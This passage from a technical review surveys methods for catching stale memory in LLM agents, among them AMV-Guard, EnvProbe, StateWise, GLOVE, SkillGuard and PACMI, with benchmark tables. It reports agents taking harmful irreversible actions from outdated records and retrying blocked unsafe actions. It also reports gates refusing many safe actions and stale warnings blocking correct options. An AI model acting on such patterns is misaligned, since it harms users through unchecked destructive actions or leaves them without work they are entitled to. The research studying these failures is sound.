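$$\text{VOI}(q) = V(b) - \left[\lambda\, C(q) + \mathbb{E}_o\, V(b^{q,o})\right]$$

where $V(b)$ is the expected cost of stopping now and choosing between acting and declining, given the current beliefs $b$. $C(q)$ is the cost of the check, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $b^{q,o}$ is what the agent would believe after answer $o$. In the example above with $\theta = 10$, stopping costs 1 and probing costs 0.74, so the probe is worth 0.26.

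The gate can refuse too many actions if it looks only one check ahead. Suppose the port 8080 record has two conditions, a test server and no other connections, and each independently has a 30% chance of being false. A wrong kill has a loss of 10, declining has a loss of 1, and a perfect check of either condition adds 0.1. Confirming one condition still leaves an expected loss of 3 from acting, so the agent would decline anyway, and neither check seems worthwhile by itself. But if the agent checks the first condition and then, if it holds, the second, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7 \times (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.68$, which is lower than the loss from declining. AMV-Guard therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. On development data, this raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%.

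The main test used ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools for messages, contacts, Wi-Fi settings and the like. An agent stored facts in one session, and the researchers then sometimes changed the simulated world without telling the agent. They also made some checks noisy, contradictory or unavailable. The test had 640 cases, each run three times. The first two columns cover 600 of them, leaving out the 40 in which the proposed action was already wrong for reasons unrelated to memory.

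| Policy | Harmful actions run (%) | Cases with an action run (%) | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Make every available check | 23.7 | 62.7 | 1.98 | 74.6 |
| Choose all checks in advance | 0.0 | 38.8 | 1.84 | 72.3 |
| AMV-Guard | 0.0 | 44.2 | 1.22 | 73.9 |

AMV-Guard ran no harmful actions at the gate and did a third less checking than the policy that chose its checks in advance. It ran an action in only 44% of cases, largely because only a third of the originally proposed actions were safe. It ran all of those, and the other actions it ran were new proposals that the agent made after learning what had changed. In another 32% of cases, the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24% the gate declined.

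Checking everything was not enough, because the policy that did so still acted when the remaining risk was high. An adapted version of *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a method for weighing the drawbacks of exploring before an agent commits, made very few checks and took harmful actions in 63.6% of cases. Most of this harm does not show up in the completion rates. When the agent always acted, 68.2% of all runs succeeded and 68.8% did some harm, so at least 37% did both.

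How often the gate checks before acting depends on the losses it is given. When Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memory the same and changed only the size of the loss, AMV-Guard checked in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It ran harmful actions in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases and none of the high-loss cases. Underestimating a loss can therefore remove most of the protection.

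The second test used 100 tasks from AppWorld, each run with correct memory and with outdated memory. It was a simpler test of the method because the gate treated everything an action depended on as a single premise with a single check.

| Policy | Harmful actions run at the gate (%) | Runs with any harm (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.9 | 19.5 | 35.5 | 0 |
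| Choose all checks in advance | 8.4 | 10.5 | 30.5 | 2.66 |
| AMV-Guard | 7.9 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 2.09 |
| Make every available check | 6.3 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 5.60 |

For every 100 runs, AMV-Guard prevented 9.5 harmful runs but completed 7.5 fewer tasks than using no gate. Leaving aside the resources used by the checks, this is worthwhile if one harmful run is worse than about 0.8 unfinished tasks. Checking everything instead of using AMV-Guard loses about 11 more completed tasks for each additional harmful run prevented. The differences between AMV-Guard and choosing checks in advance are too small to distinguish from chance. AMV-Guard also refused about 30% of the safe actions in these runs.

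### Choosing which memory to check

AMV-Guard needs estimates of probability and loss, which many developers don't have. EnvProbe, described by Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, uses a simpler score. Before each action, the agent rates every belief $i$ in its model of the world:

$$\rho_i = c_i + d_i + s_i + u_i$$

The four terms, each between 0 and 1, measure how important the belief is to the task ($c_i$), how directly the proposed action depends on it ($d_i$), how long ago the agent last checked it ($s_i$), and the model's reported uncertainty about it ($u_i$). The agent probes the belief with the highest score if that score passes a threshold and the agent has probes left. A probe reveals the true value but uses a step that the agent could have spent on the task.

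Song and Cai tested this with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds whose state changed during the task. In the world about tools that depend on each other, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it probed at regular intervals. In the two worlds about objects and routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

The first two terms, importance and dependence, contributed most. A score using only these two reached 49.1% in the tool world, better than the full score. Removing only the model's uncertainty gave 48.8%, but the agent then completed 8.2% of its tasks instead of 20.5%. Song and Cai explain this as a trade-off between correcting beliefs and having steps left for the task.

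EnvProbe's advantage over not probing at all is less certain. In one comparison in the object and route worlds, an agent that never probed ended with 38.7% of its beliefs correct, compared with 34.1% for EnvProbe. These figures may come from different sets of runs, because the result for another policy also differs between comparisons. When Wang and colleagues adapted EnvProbe to ToolSandbox, it ran harmful actions in 49.0% of cases. That version never declined to act, so it had no safe alternative when a check left a premise uncertain.

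A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which beliefs to check because it misses confident mistakes. If an agent has ten wrong beliefs and is confident in six of them, checking only the beliefs it doubts can find at most four. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked small language models how confident they were in their proposed changes to servers and databases. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest confidence band, and their confidence barely predicted which ones were safe.

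Agents also often fail to check memories that sound settled. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave models six short memories and let them look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory warned that a discount had lost customers and shouldn't be used again, and in half the cases a later record had withdrawn the warning. In the main run, six models looked up this memory's source about 20% of the time. When the warning was out of date, they still followed it in 77% of runs. Using one of the two lookups on that memory raised correct decisions from 23% to 97%. Ten other models gained 62 percentage points in a similar test.

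Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory didn't help. A one-sentence instruction to start by checking any memory that limits or forbids an option raised the share of correct decisions from 11% to 100%. The test favored this rule because the outdated warning was about the option that was correct in the new situation. Still, the rule is easy to try when an agent can make only a few checks.

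### Replanning without one record

An agent can also test directly whether a record matters, by planning again without it. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, do this for coding agents that keep facts about their projects. One such fact might be that a certain branch of the code isn't protected. Relying on it, the agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's history. StateWise then takes these steps:

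1. Find the records behind the proposal. The program removes or changes one record at a time and has the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is critical to the decision.
2. Check those records. A read-only command settles facts that a machine can observe, like the branch's protection. For facts about what the developer wants, the agent asks the developer.
3. Repair any wrong record within the scope that the evidence covers, and keep the old version as history.
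4. Plan again. In this example, the agent now opens a pull request instead.
5. Check the new action against the repaired records and the safety rules. If a needed fact is still unknown, the agent stops.

The main test had 150 coding cases. The agent should act in 125 of them and stop in the other 25. The planner was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes (%) | Unsafe runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
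| Correct record | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| Wrong record | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Record deleted | 45.3 | 9.3 |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3 | 0.0 |

Deleting the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe runs but recovered few of the tasks, because the agent still needed the information. StateWise did better than the plain agent did with a correct record, so its gain can't all come from restoring that record. Its extra planning and the developer's answers may have helped with other problems.

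Telling the agent to refresh its information worked much less well than StateWise. On a second set of 150 cases, the agent given this instruction refreshed its information in 105 cases and reached 42.0% correct outcomes, with 15.3% unsafe runs. StateWise reached 88.7% correct outcomes with no unsafe runs. On the main set, asking a person to approve each action also prevented unsafe runs, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct.

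Most of StateWise's benefit comes from checking and repairing records. Without either step, it completed none of the tasks that required an action. Removing the final safety check lowered correct outcomes by only 2.7 points. The repairs also lasted. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, about the same as with memory that was correct from the start.

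These tests changed only one record at a time and used simulated developers who could answer the questions. Removing one record at a time can also miss an error that several records share. If two records both wrongly describe the process on port 8080 as a test server, deleting either one leaves the plan unchanged, so neither looks critical. Testing each record this way also requires at least one more planning call.

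### Premises that nobody lists

A gate can't check a premise it hasn't identified. On the kinds of tools it had seen in training, AMV-Guard found every critical premise and ran no harmful actions. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, it found 95.9% of critical premises and ran harmful actions in 8.2% of cases. With unfamiliar data formats, it found 92.5% and ran harmful actions in 15.2% of cases. The rules based on a tool's documentation found all the premises for familiar tools but only 12.6% for unfamiliar ones, so the language model had to identify the rest.

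Zheng and colleagues measured the same problem on a real database. They tested sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, while another program changed the data. When the check covered all the conditions that mattered, no unsafe change got through. They then added five dangers that the listed conditions didn't cover, such as another job starting to use a file just before the agent deleted it. All five got past the check in every trial.

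A cruder check, which blocks the action if anything in the record has changed, stopped three of the five. It missed the other two because the relevant change was in a different table. It also blocked the action after 80% of the changes that didn't affect safety. The agent safely completed 38.1% of its operations with this check, compared with 74.4% with the check of specific conditions. For an action like killing a process, a developer could reasonably use both checks and ask a person when only the crude one blocks the action.

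Checking the environment when a lesson is written can help identify the conditions under which it applies, but someone still has to think of what to check. In the port example, an agent could confirm that the process is a test server with no connections and still not know that a colleague plans to use it in five minutes.

### Checks that come too early or too late

Even a correct answer can go out of date before the agent uses it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this problem in agents that control a web browser. The page can change while the model is choosing its next click, and the click then lands on something else. Checking for relevant changes immediately before acting leaves less time for this to happen but doesn't rule it out.

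When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a separate check and the write that followed, 45.5% of operations were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe, because so little time passed between the check and the write. Putting the condition inside the write command removed the problem for the listed conditions, because the database then tested the condition and made the change in one step.

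An agent can't always do this outside a database, but it can often make its action more specific. If it looks up port 8080 and finds that process 4312 is a test server, it should kill process 4312, not whatever is using the port by then. The program should also store the looked-up value instead of having the model copy it. In the database tests, some models made mistakes when they had to repeat the version number they had seen, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, compared with none when the program stored the number.

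Some agents check only after they have done harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels first, then finds no suitable seat and reports the problem, but the user now has no flight. The paper's benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 59.5% of pairs.

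### Refusing too often

*AgentAbstain* uses pairs, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. Tests of a memory gate need a similar safeguard. Wang and colleagues tried many settings of AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox. No harmful actions ran under a range of these settings, but within that range, the share of cases in which any action ran varied from 0% to 46.5%. A report of zero harm therefore means little unless it also gives the number of safe actions that the gate allowed.

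A stale memory can also make an agent refuse an action wrongly. In Nakayashiki's test, the outdated record was a warning, and following it made the agent reject the best option. If a developer adds "never kill the process on port 8080" after the June outage and payments later move to another server, the new rule will block harmless deployments. Warnings need checking as much as permissions do, though an unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a payment outage.

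The content of a refusal message also matters. After a justified block, the models tested by Zheng and colleagues tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time when the message gave only a version change and a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when it named the failed condition and its current value. These were small models, but a specific message adds little overhead and gives the agent information it can use to plan its next step.

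Agents can also learn from experience when to act and when to check. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox and tried each available kind of move from the same starting state: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They trained a small model on the 3,115 outcomes to predict success, cost and the risk of a serious error. Using this model to guide a Qwen3-4B agent raised the agent's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575.

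That gain is modest, and the results depended heavily on how often the small model overrode the agent. The best rule returned control to the agent once the small model had proposed the same kind of move three times in a row.

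## Finding and repairing stale entries in the memory store

Checks before an action can't catch every stale record, so the agent discovers some only when an action has an unexpected result. It then has to work out whether the record is out of date or the result was a fluke. If it leaves a stale record in the store, it will probably retrieve that record again for the next similar task.

The deletion rule based on past usefulness is slow to remove stale records because a record's average score must fall first. With a threshold of 0.7, a fix that had worked ten times would have to fail five times before the agent deleted it.

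### When a result contradicts a record

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, describe a faster method that a developer can add to an existing memory. Each record contains a state, an action and an outcome. After every action, the program goes through these steps:

1. Find the matching records. These have the same action and an equivalent state. In a grid world, that means the same square. If nothing matches, the result is simply new experience.
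2. Measure the surprise. The program calculates how often the new outcome appears among the matching records.
3. Wait for repetition. One surprise may be noise, so the program counts surprises in a row for the same state and action. An expected result resets the count.
4. Get fresh evidence. If the action is safe to repeat, the program repeats it from the same state. If not, it holds the matching records back from retrieval and waits until the situation comes up again or a harmless test becomes available.
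5. Replace the old records. The program deletes all the matching records and stores the fresh outcomes.

The new outcome $s'_t$ counts as surprising if

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{hist}}(s'_t \mid s_t, a_t) < \epsilon$$

where the left side is the share of matching records with that outcome, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose the memory has 20 records of clicking a certain button, of which 17 led to a checkout page and 3 to a login page. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, another login page is not surprising, because its share is 0.15. An error page has a share of 0, so it is.

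An outcome the agent has never seen always has a share of 0, which is why the third step matters. If a page fails to load 5% of the time by chance, the first failure looks like a change, but three failures in a row would happen by chance only 1 time in 8,000. However, the agent has to get the bad result several times before it corrects its memory, which is acceptable for a page that won't load but not for a payment outage.

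The program also needs a good definition of when two states are equivalent. In WebShop, a simulated online store, Yin and Du tried ignoring product attributes such as color and size when matching pages. The program then treated different pages as the same state and found many contradictions. It used 38.8 steps per episode on checking, compared with 1.5 when it matched on some of the attributes, and the agent's average reward was 0.41 instead of 0.68.

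GLOVE would probably miss the change on port 8080, because the deployment succeeds in June just as it did in March. The program would detect the change only if the outcome included the state of the payment system, or if somebody linked a later alert to that action. Even then it should withhold the record, because repeating the action would kill the payment process again.

### How many retries are enough

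If an action can have several outcomes, one retry doesn't show how likely each of them is. Yin and Du use a known statistical bound for this. Suppose there are $K$ possible outcomes, and the program wants the errors in its estimated probabilities to add up to at most $\eta$, with confidence $1-\delta$. It is then enough to repeat the action $\alpha$ times, where

$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\,(K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\eta^2}$$

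With two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this gives

$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\,(1.386 + 2.996)}{0.04} \approx 219.1$$

so 220 retries are enough. A total error of 0.2 here means that each of the two probabilities is off by at most 0.1. With ten possible outcomes, the number rises to 497. In a deterministic environment one retry is enough.

Few agents can repeat an action 220 times, but they rarely need such a precise estimate. Showing that an old record no longer holds takes much less evidence. If an action used to succeed 90% of the time, the chance of three failures in a row under the old conditions would be 0.001. GLOVE therefore starts with a few retries and adds more only if the results keep disagreeing.

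The bound also assumes that every retry starts from the same state and doesn't affect the next one. Many real actions break this assumption. For example, after the first kill, no process is left on the port.

### What GLOVE recovers after a change

Yin and Du let agents fill their memories in an environment, then changed that environment twice. In WebShop, an advertisement page appeared after the agent clicked "Buy Now". Only one button on the page led back to the purchase, and each change made a different button the right one. In FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, each change moved the holes. The table gives the percentage of 20 rounds that GPT-4o solved. MemoryBank is a memory system that gives older records less weight.

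| Memory | WebShop, original | First change | Second change | FrozenLake, original | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain retrieval | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain retrieval with GLOVE | 85 | 85 | 95 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| MemoryBank | 85 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 45 |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 65 |

With GPT-4o, the changes in WebShop mostly removed the benefit of memory, and stale records did little additional harm. Plain retrieval fell from 85% to 0%, but the agent without memory scored only 5% and 0% after the same changes. Stale records did harm other models. After the first change in WebShop, Llama-3.3-70B solved ten of 20 rounds without memory and none with plain retrieval.

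Stale memory also lowered GPT-4o's score when the change was hidden. In another version of WebShop, "warm color" first meant yellow and later meant red. The pages looked the same, so the change showed only in the score. After the change, the agent scored 87.5 without memory, 75 with plain retrieval and 93.8 with GLOVE. But GLOVE made no difference with a memory that summarizes records into general insights, where the agent scored 75 either way.

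These gains require extra interaction with the environment. In WebShop, before the environment changed, MemoryBank used 116 interactions without GLOVE and 118 with it. After the first change, it used 128 without GLOVE and 254 with it. After the second, it used 136 without GLOVE and 419 with it. Part of GLOVE's advantage over the other agents may come from these extra tries.

Checking can also make results worse when the change is mild. In one FrozenLake test with Grok-3, an agent whose old experience still worked succeeded in 95% of rounds after the first change without GLOVE, and in 70% with it. Yin and Du suggest that the unnecessary probing disturbed the agent.

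Holding records back is slower than retrying the action. In FrozenLake, the agent took six more episodes to recover from one change and nine more to recover from the other when it held records back. Holding records back did work on a small robot that had to find a blue block in a cardboard maze. After the researchers swapped the blue and green blocks, the robot found the green one at the remembered place, updated its record and then found the blue one.

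### Warnings that never get retested

A simpler way to handle change is to trust the most recent result. This works when the stale record recommends an action, because the agent tries the action, sees it fail and stores the failure. It doesn't work when the stale record warns against an action, because an agent that follows the warning never tries the action and so has no newer result to store.

Yin and Du found this problem with a Qwen3-30B agent in FrozenLake. After the first change to the environment, moving down led into a hole, and the agent recorded it. The second change made moving down safe again, but the agent avoided it because of the record, so it never got the result that would have corrected the record. With a memory that kept only the latest result, the agent didn't move down once in 381 actions after the second change. Yin and Du call this a "self-confirming exploration deadlock".

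They compared GLOVE with six simpler rules. The first two columns of figures show successes out of 20. The last column shows successes when every method had 310 interactions in total after the first change, including those GLOVE used for checking.

| Rule | After first change | After second change | Successes in 310 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the latest result | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Keep the latest three results | 16 | 0 | 16 |
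| Use the latest five results | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Give recent results more weight | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Reset when a statistical test detects a change | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Clear the whole memory every 30 steps | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| GLOVE | 16 | 15 | 31 |

All five rules that depend on new results failed completely after the second change, because the agent avoided the action that would have produced those results. Clearing the memory ended this avoidance but also deleted records that were still correct. Targeted retesting did much better, and extra interaction doesn't explain the difference because the total amount of interaction was fixed.

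The surprise rule alone can't explain this success, because it checks only actions the agent has just taken. Yin and Du write that GLOVE also targets suspected stale records, even when the agent avoids the recorded action. A developer who copies only the surprise rule could therefore reach the same deadlock.

Warnings in memory need a separate trigger for retesting, such as a schedule or a change in a related record. A rough calculation can set the schedule. Suppose avoiding an action adds five minutes to each task, the agent does ten such tasks a week, and a test takes one minute. If the chance that the warning is out of date is $p$, a test saves $50p$ minutes on average in the first week, which is more time than the test takes when $p$ is above 2%.

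The test must also be safe if the warning is still correct. Falling into a simulated hole does no harm, but an agent shouldn't test a warning about port 8080 by killing the process using that port. It can look up which process that is and retire the warning if the payment system has moved.

### Testing skills before they fail

Some changes are visible before any agent runs into them, such as when a package registry announces a new version or a web address starts to redirect. But most such changes don't matter to a given record. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a version number, which is harmless in a comment but matters in a list of required packages because the skill depends on it.

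Their system, SkillGuard, checks written skills as follows:

1. Find everything in the skill that refers to the outside world, such as web addresses, package versions, settings and login methods. Fixed patterns find the obvious ones, and a language model adds assumptions that the text only implies.
2. Label each one as operational, if the skill needs it in order to work, or incidental.
3. Compare the operational ones with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package registries.
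4. If one no longer holds, give a model the failed assumption, its place in the text and the new value if known, and have it repair the skill.

On known changes, every alert SkillGuard raised was correct with all five models tested. The best model found 76% of the changes and the weakest found 24%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on 599 control cases in which nothing important had changed. Checking every reference without the second step gave false alarms in 40% of cases and found 30% of the changes.

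A test on 49 real skills is closer to actual use, because SkillGuard didn't get a list of changes. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of which reviewers had already marked as outdated, for a precision of 86%. The reviewers later decided that the other two alerts were also correct. But SkillGuard missed ten of the 22 skills they had originally marked as outdated (45%), so a skill that passes this check can still be stale.

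Repair succeeded 78% of the time when the model was told which assumption had failed, and 10% when it was told only that the skill was stale. The second prompt is a weak baseline, since it didn't say what had changed. With a plain description of the change, repair succeeded 60% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference from 78%. Fan and colleagues didn't run the repaired skills, and counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text. Changes to login methods were the hardest to repair, and the model repaired none of the three in one breakdown.

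SkillGuard suits facts that somebody publishes. It could catch the renamed deployment command from April, but not a change in which process is using port 8080 on a company's server, because no public registry lists that.

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies fixed rules to a whole library of skills, with almost no model calls. It merges duplicates, repairs skills that often fail, retires rarely used ones that have duplicates, and adds missing checks. With the cleaned library, seven existing agents gained only 0 to 2.9 percentage points on ALFWorld tasks, where success meant producing exactly the annotated plan. Because the rules rely partly on failure logs, they often find a stale skill only after it has caused failures.

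### Updating the records that depend on a stale one

Correcting one record may leave in place others that were based on it. Suppose the agent concluded from "the process on port 8080 is a test server" that deployments need no approval. When the first record turns out to be wrong, nothing directly contradicts the second, so the agent may go on using it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store links between such records and follow them when something changes. Their system gives every record one of four states:

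- Active: the record can support current decisions.
- Needs verification: something that supported the record has changed.
- Historical only: the record is a past decision that used a fact now in doubt.
- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced the record.

If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the record of living in Sydney as superseded. It marks an assumption about the user's commute, which relied on that record, as needing verification, and a past recommendation based on that assumption as historical only. Other records stay active, even if they mention Sydney. During retrieval, the system ranks each record higher or lower depending on its state and whether the question is about the present or the past. Before answering, it also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact.

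In a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of this gain came from checking the question's assumptions. Without that step, errors on the 100 questions with an outdated assumption rose from 3 to 50. When PACMI didn't follow the links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$).

The links had little chance to affect the test results. Each case had only six old memories, and the system retrieved up to five entries at a time, so the model nearly always received the new fact. People also supplied all the links, whereas a real memory system would have to find them.

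*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same lead author, addresses that problem. Its system, StateGraph, looks for pairs of records that might depend on each other. For each pair, a language model then judges whether the second record would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same.

StateGraph classifies the dependency between two records by what would happen to the second if the first were invalid. The dependency is strict if the second record would fail, and weak if it would only become uncertain or if other evidence already supports it. If the second record would be unaffected, there is no dependency. When a record later becomes invalid, StateGraph also invalidates the records that strictly depend on it, unless they have gained other support. It marks weakly dependent records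 as uncertain if nothing else supports them.

For example, suppose an agent plans to schedule a review for 3 p.m. on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. The user then mentions having a flight at that time. The agent should drop the plan, since it depended on the user being free, unless a colleague has since agreed to hold the review without the user.

The researchers wrote 50 test cases and measured how well each system found the records that a change had indirectly invalidated. The F1 score below combines precision with the share of affected records found. Over-invalidation is how often a system rejected records that were still valid.

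| System | F1 (%) | Over-invalidation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 79.5 | 5.2 |
| Without the question about each pair | 65.9 | 19.0 |
| Marking every linked record as stale | 62.8 | 25.0 |
| Without following links | 45.6 | 7.0 |

If a system ignores the links between records, it misses many that a change affects, but if it rejects every linked record, it discards many good ones. Asking about each pair of linked records avoids much of both problems, though StateGraph's initial search still found only 62.5% of the true dependencies. It also used 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for plain retrieval.

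These results are preliminary. The test used one model, which both proposed the dependencies and checked them, so it could make the same mistake twice. The researchers also didn't record how many times they ran each version.

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork if each lesson's source field also lists the records it was based on. When one of those records changes, the program can find the lessons to review, though it still has to check whether each lesson holds.

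### Deleting or archiving

GLOVE deletes old records once it has fresh ones. This keeps outdated records out of the store, but earlier conditions can return. In FrozenLake, moving down was safe, then dangerous, then safe again. If GLOVE had archived the first record, the agent would have had a specific reason to retest that move.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, a paper from Amazon. Keeping stale rules in use causes negative transfer, but deleting them forces the agent to relearn them if the old conditions return. Their solution is to keep a log for each rule of when it helped or hurt and under what conditions. When a rule is deactivated, it no longer enters the prompt, but its log stays in the store.

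They tested this on stock forecasts. An agent looked at a chart of the last 20 days and predicted where the price would go over the next five. It learned rules from five large technology stocks in 2013–2016, and the test used 2017. These are the percentages of correct predictions of direction:

| Use of past experience | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2 |
| All rules in the prompt | 46.3 |
| Rules scored and rewritten in place | 51.1 |
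| Rules with logs, deactivation and guidance on which to apply | 56.5 |

Adding every rule made the forecasts worse than using no rules, while adding the managed rules made them better. But the version with managed rules differs from the others in several ways, and none of the others deleted its bad rules outright. The memory stayed fixed during the test year, so the test doesn't show whether an archived rule becomes useful again. Prices mostly rose in these years, and Cui and colleagues don't report how an agent that always predicted a rise would have scored.

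Logs can also help prevent what Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call error reproduction, in which a model relearns a deleted rule from old trajectories. If the log records why the rule failed, a program can compare new proposals with the log.

Archiving stale entries also lets an agent answer questions about the past. In the PACMI test, a system that rewrote old records in place correctly answered 42% of historical questions, while PACMI, which kept the original text, correctly answered all of them.

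An archived record must stay out of the ordinary prompt, though, even when the current record is also there. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four numbered statements and told them that a higher number meant a newer fact. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer.

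This test probably overstates the problem for ordinary records, because both models are small and many of the "outdated" facts were true in the real world. For example, one current statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated one correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. But there is little reason to take the risk, since a program can search the archive separately when a question is about the past or an active record has failed.

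Some records should be deleted completely, such as personal information that a user asks the agent to forget. For most others, a status field is enough. After the June outage, the port 8080 lesson could keep its original text and gain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Inactive since June |
| Reason | The process on port 8080 now handles live payments |
| Evidence | The process lookup and the payment alert from the June deployment |
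| Reconsider when | A lookup shows that the payment system no longer uses the port |
| Records to review | "Deployments on this machine need no approval" |
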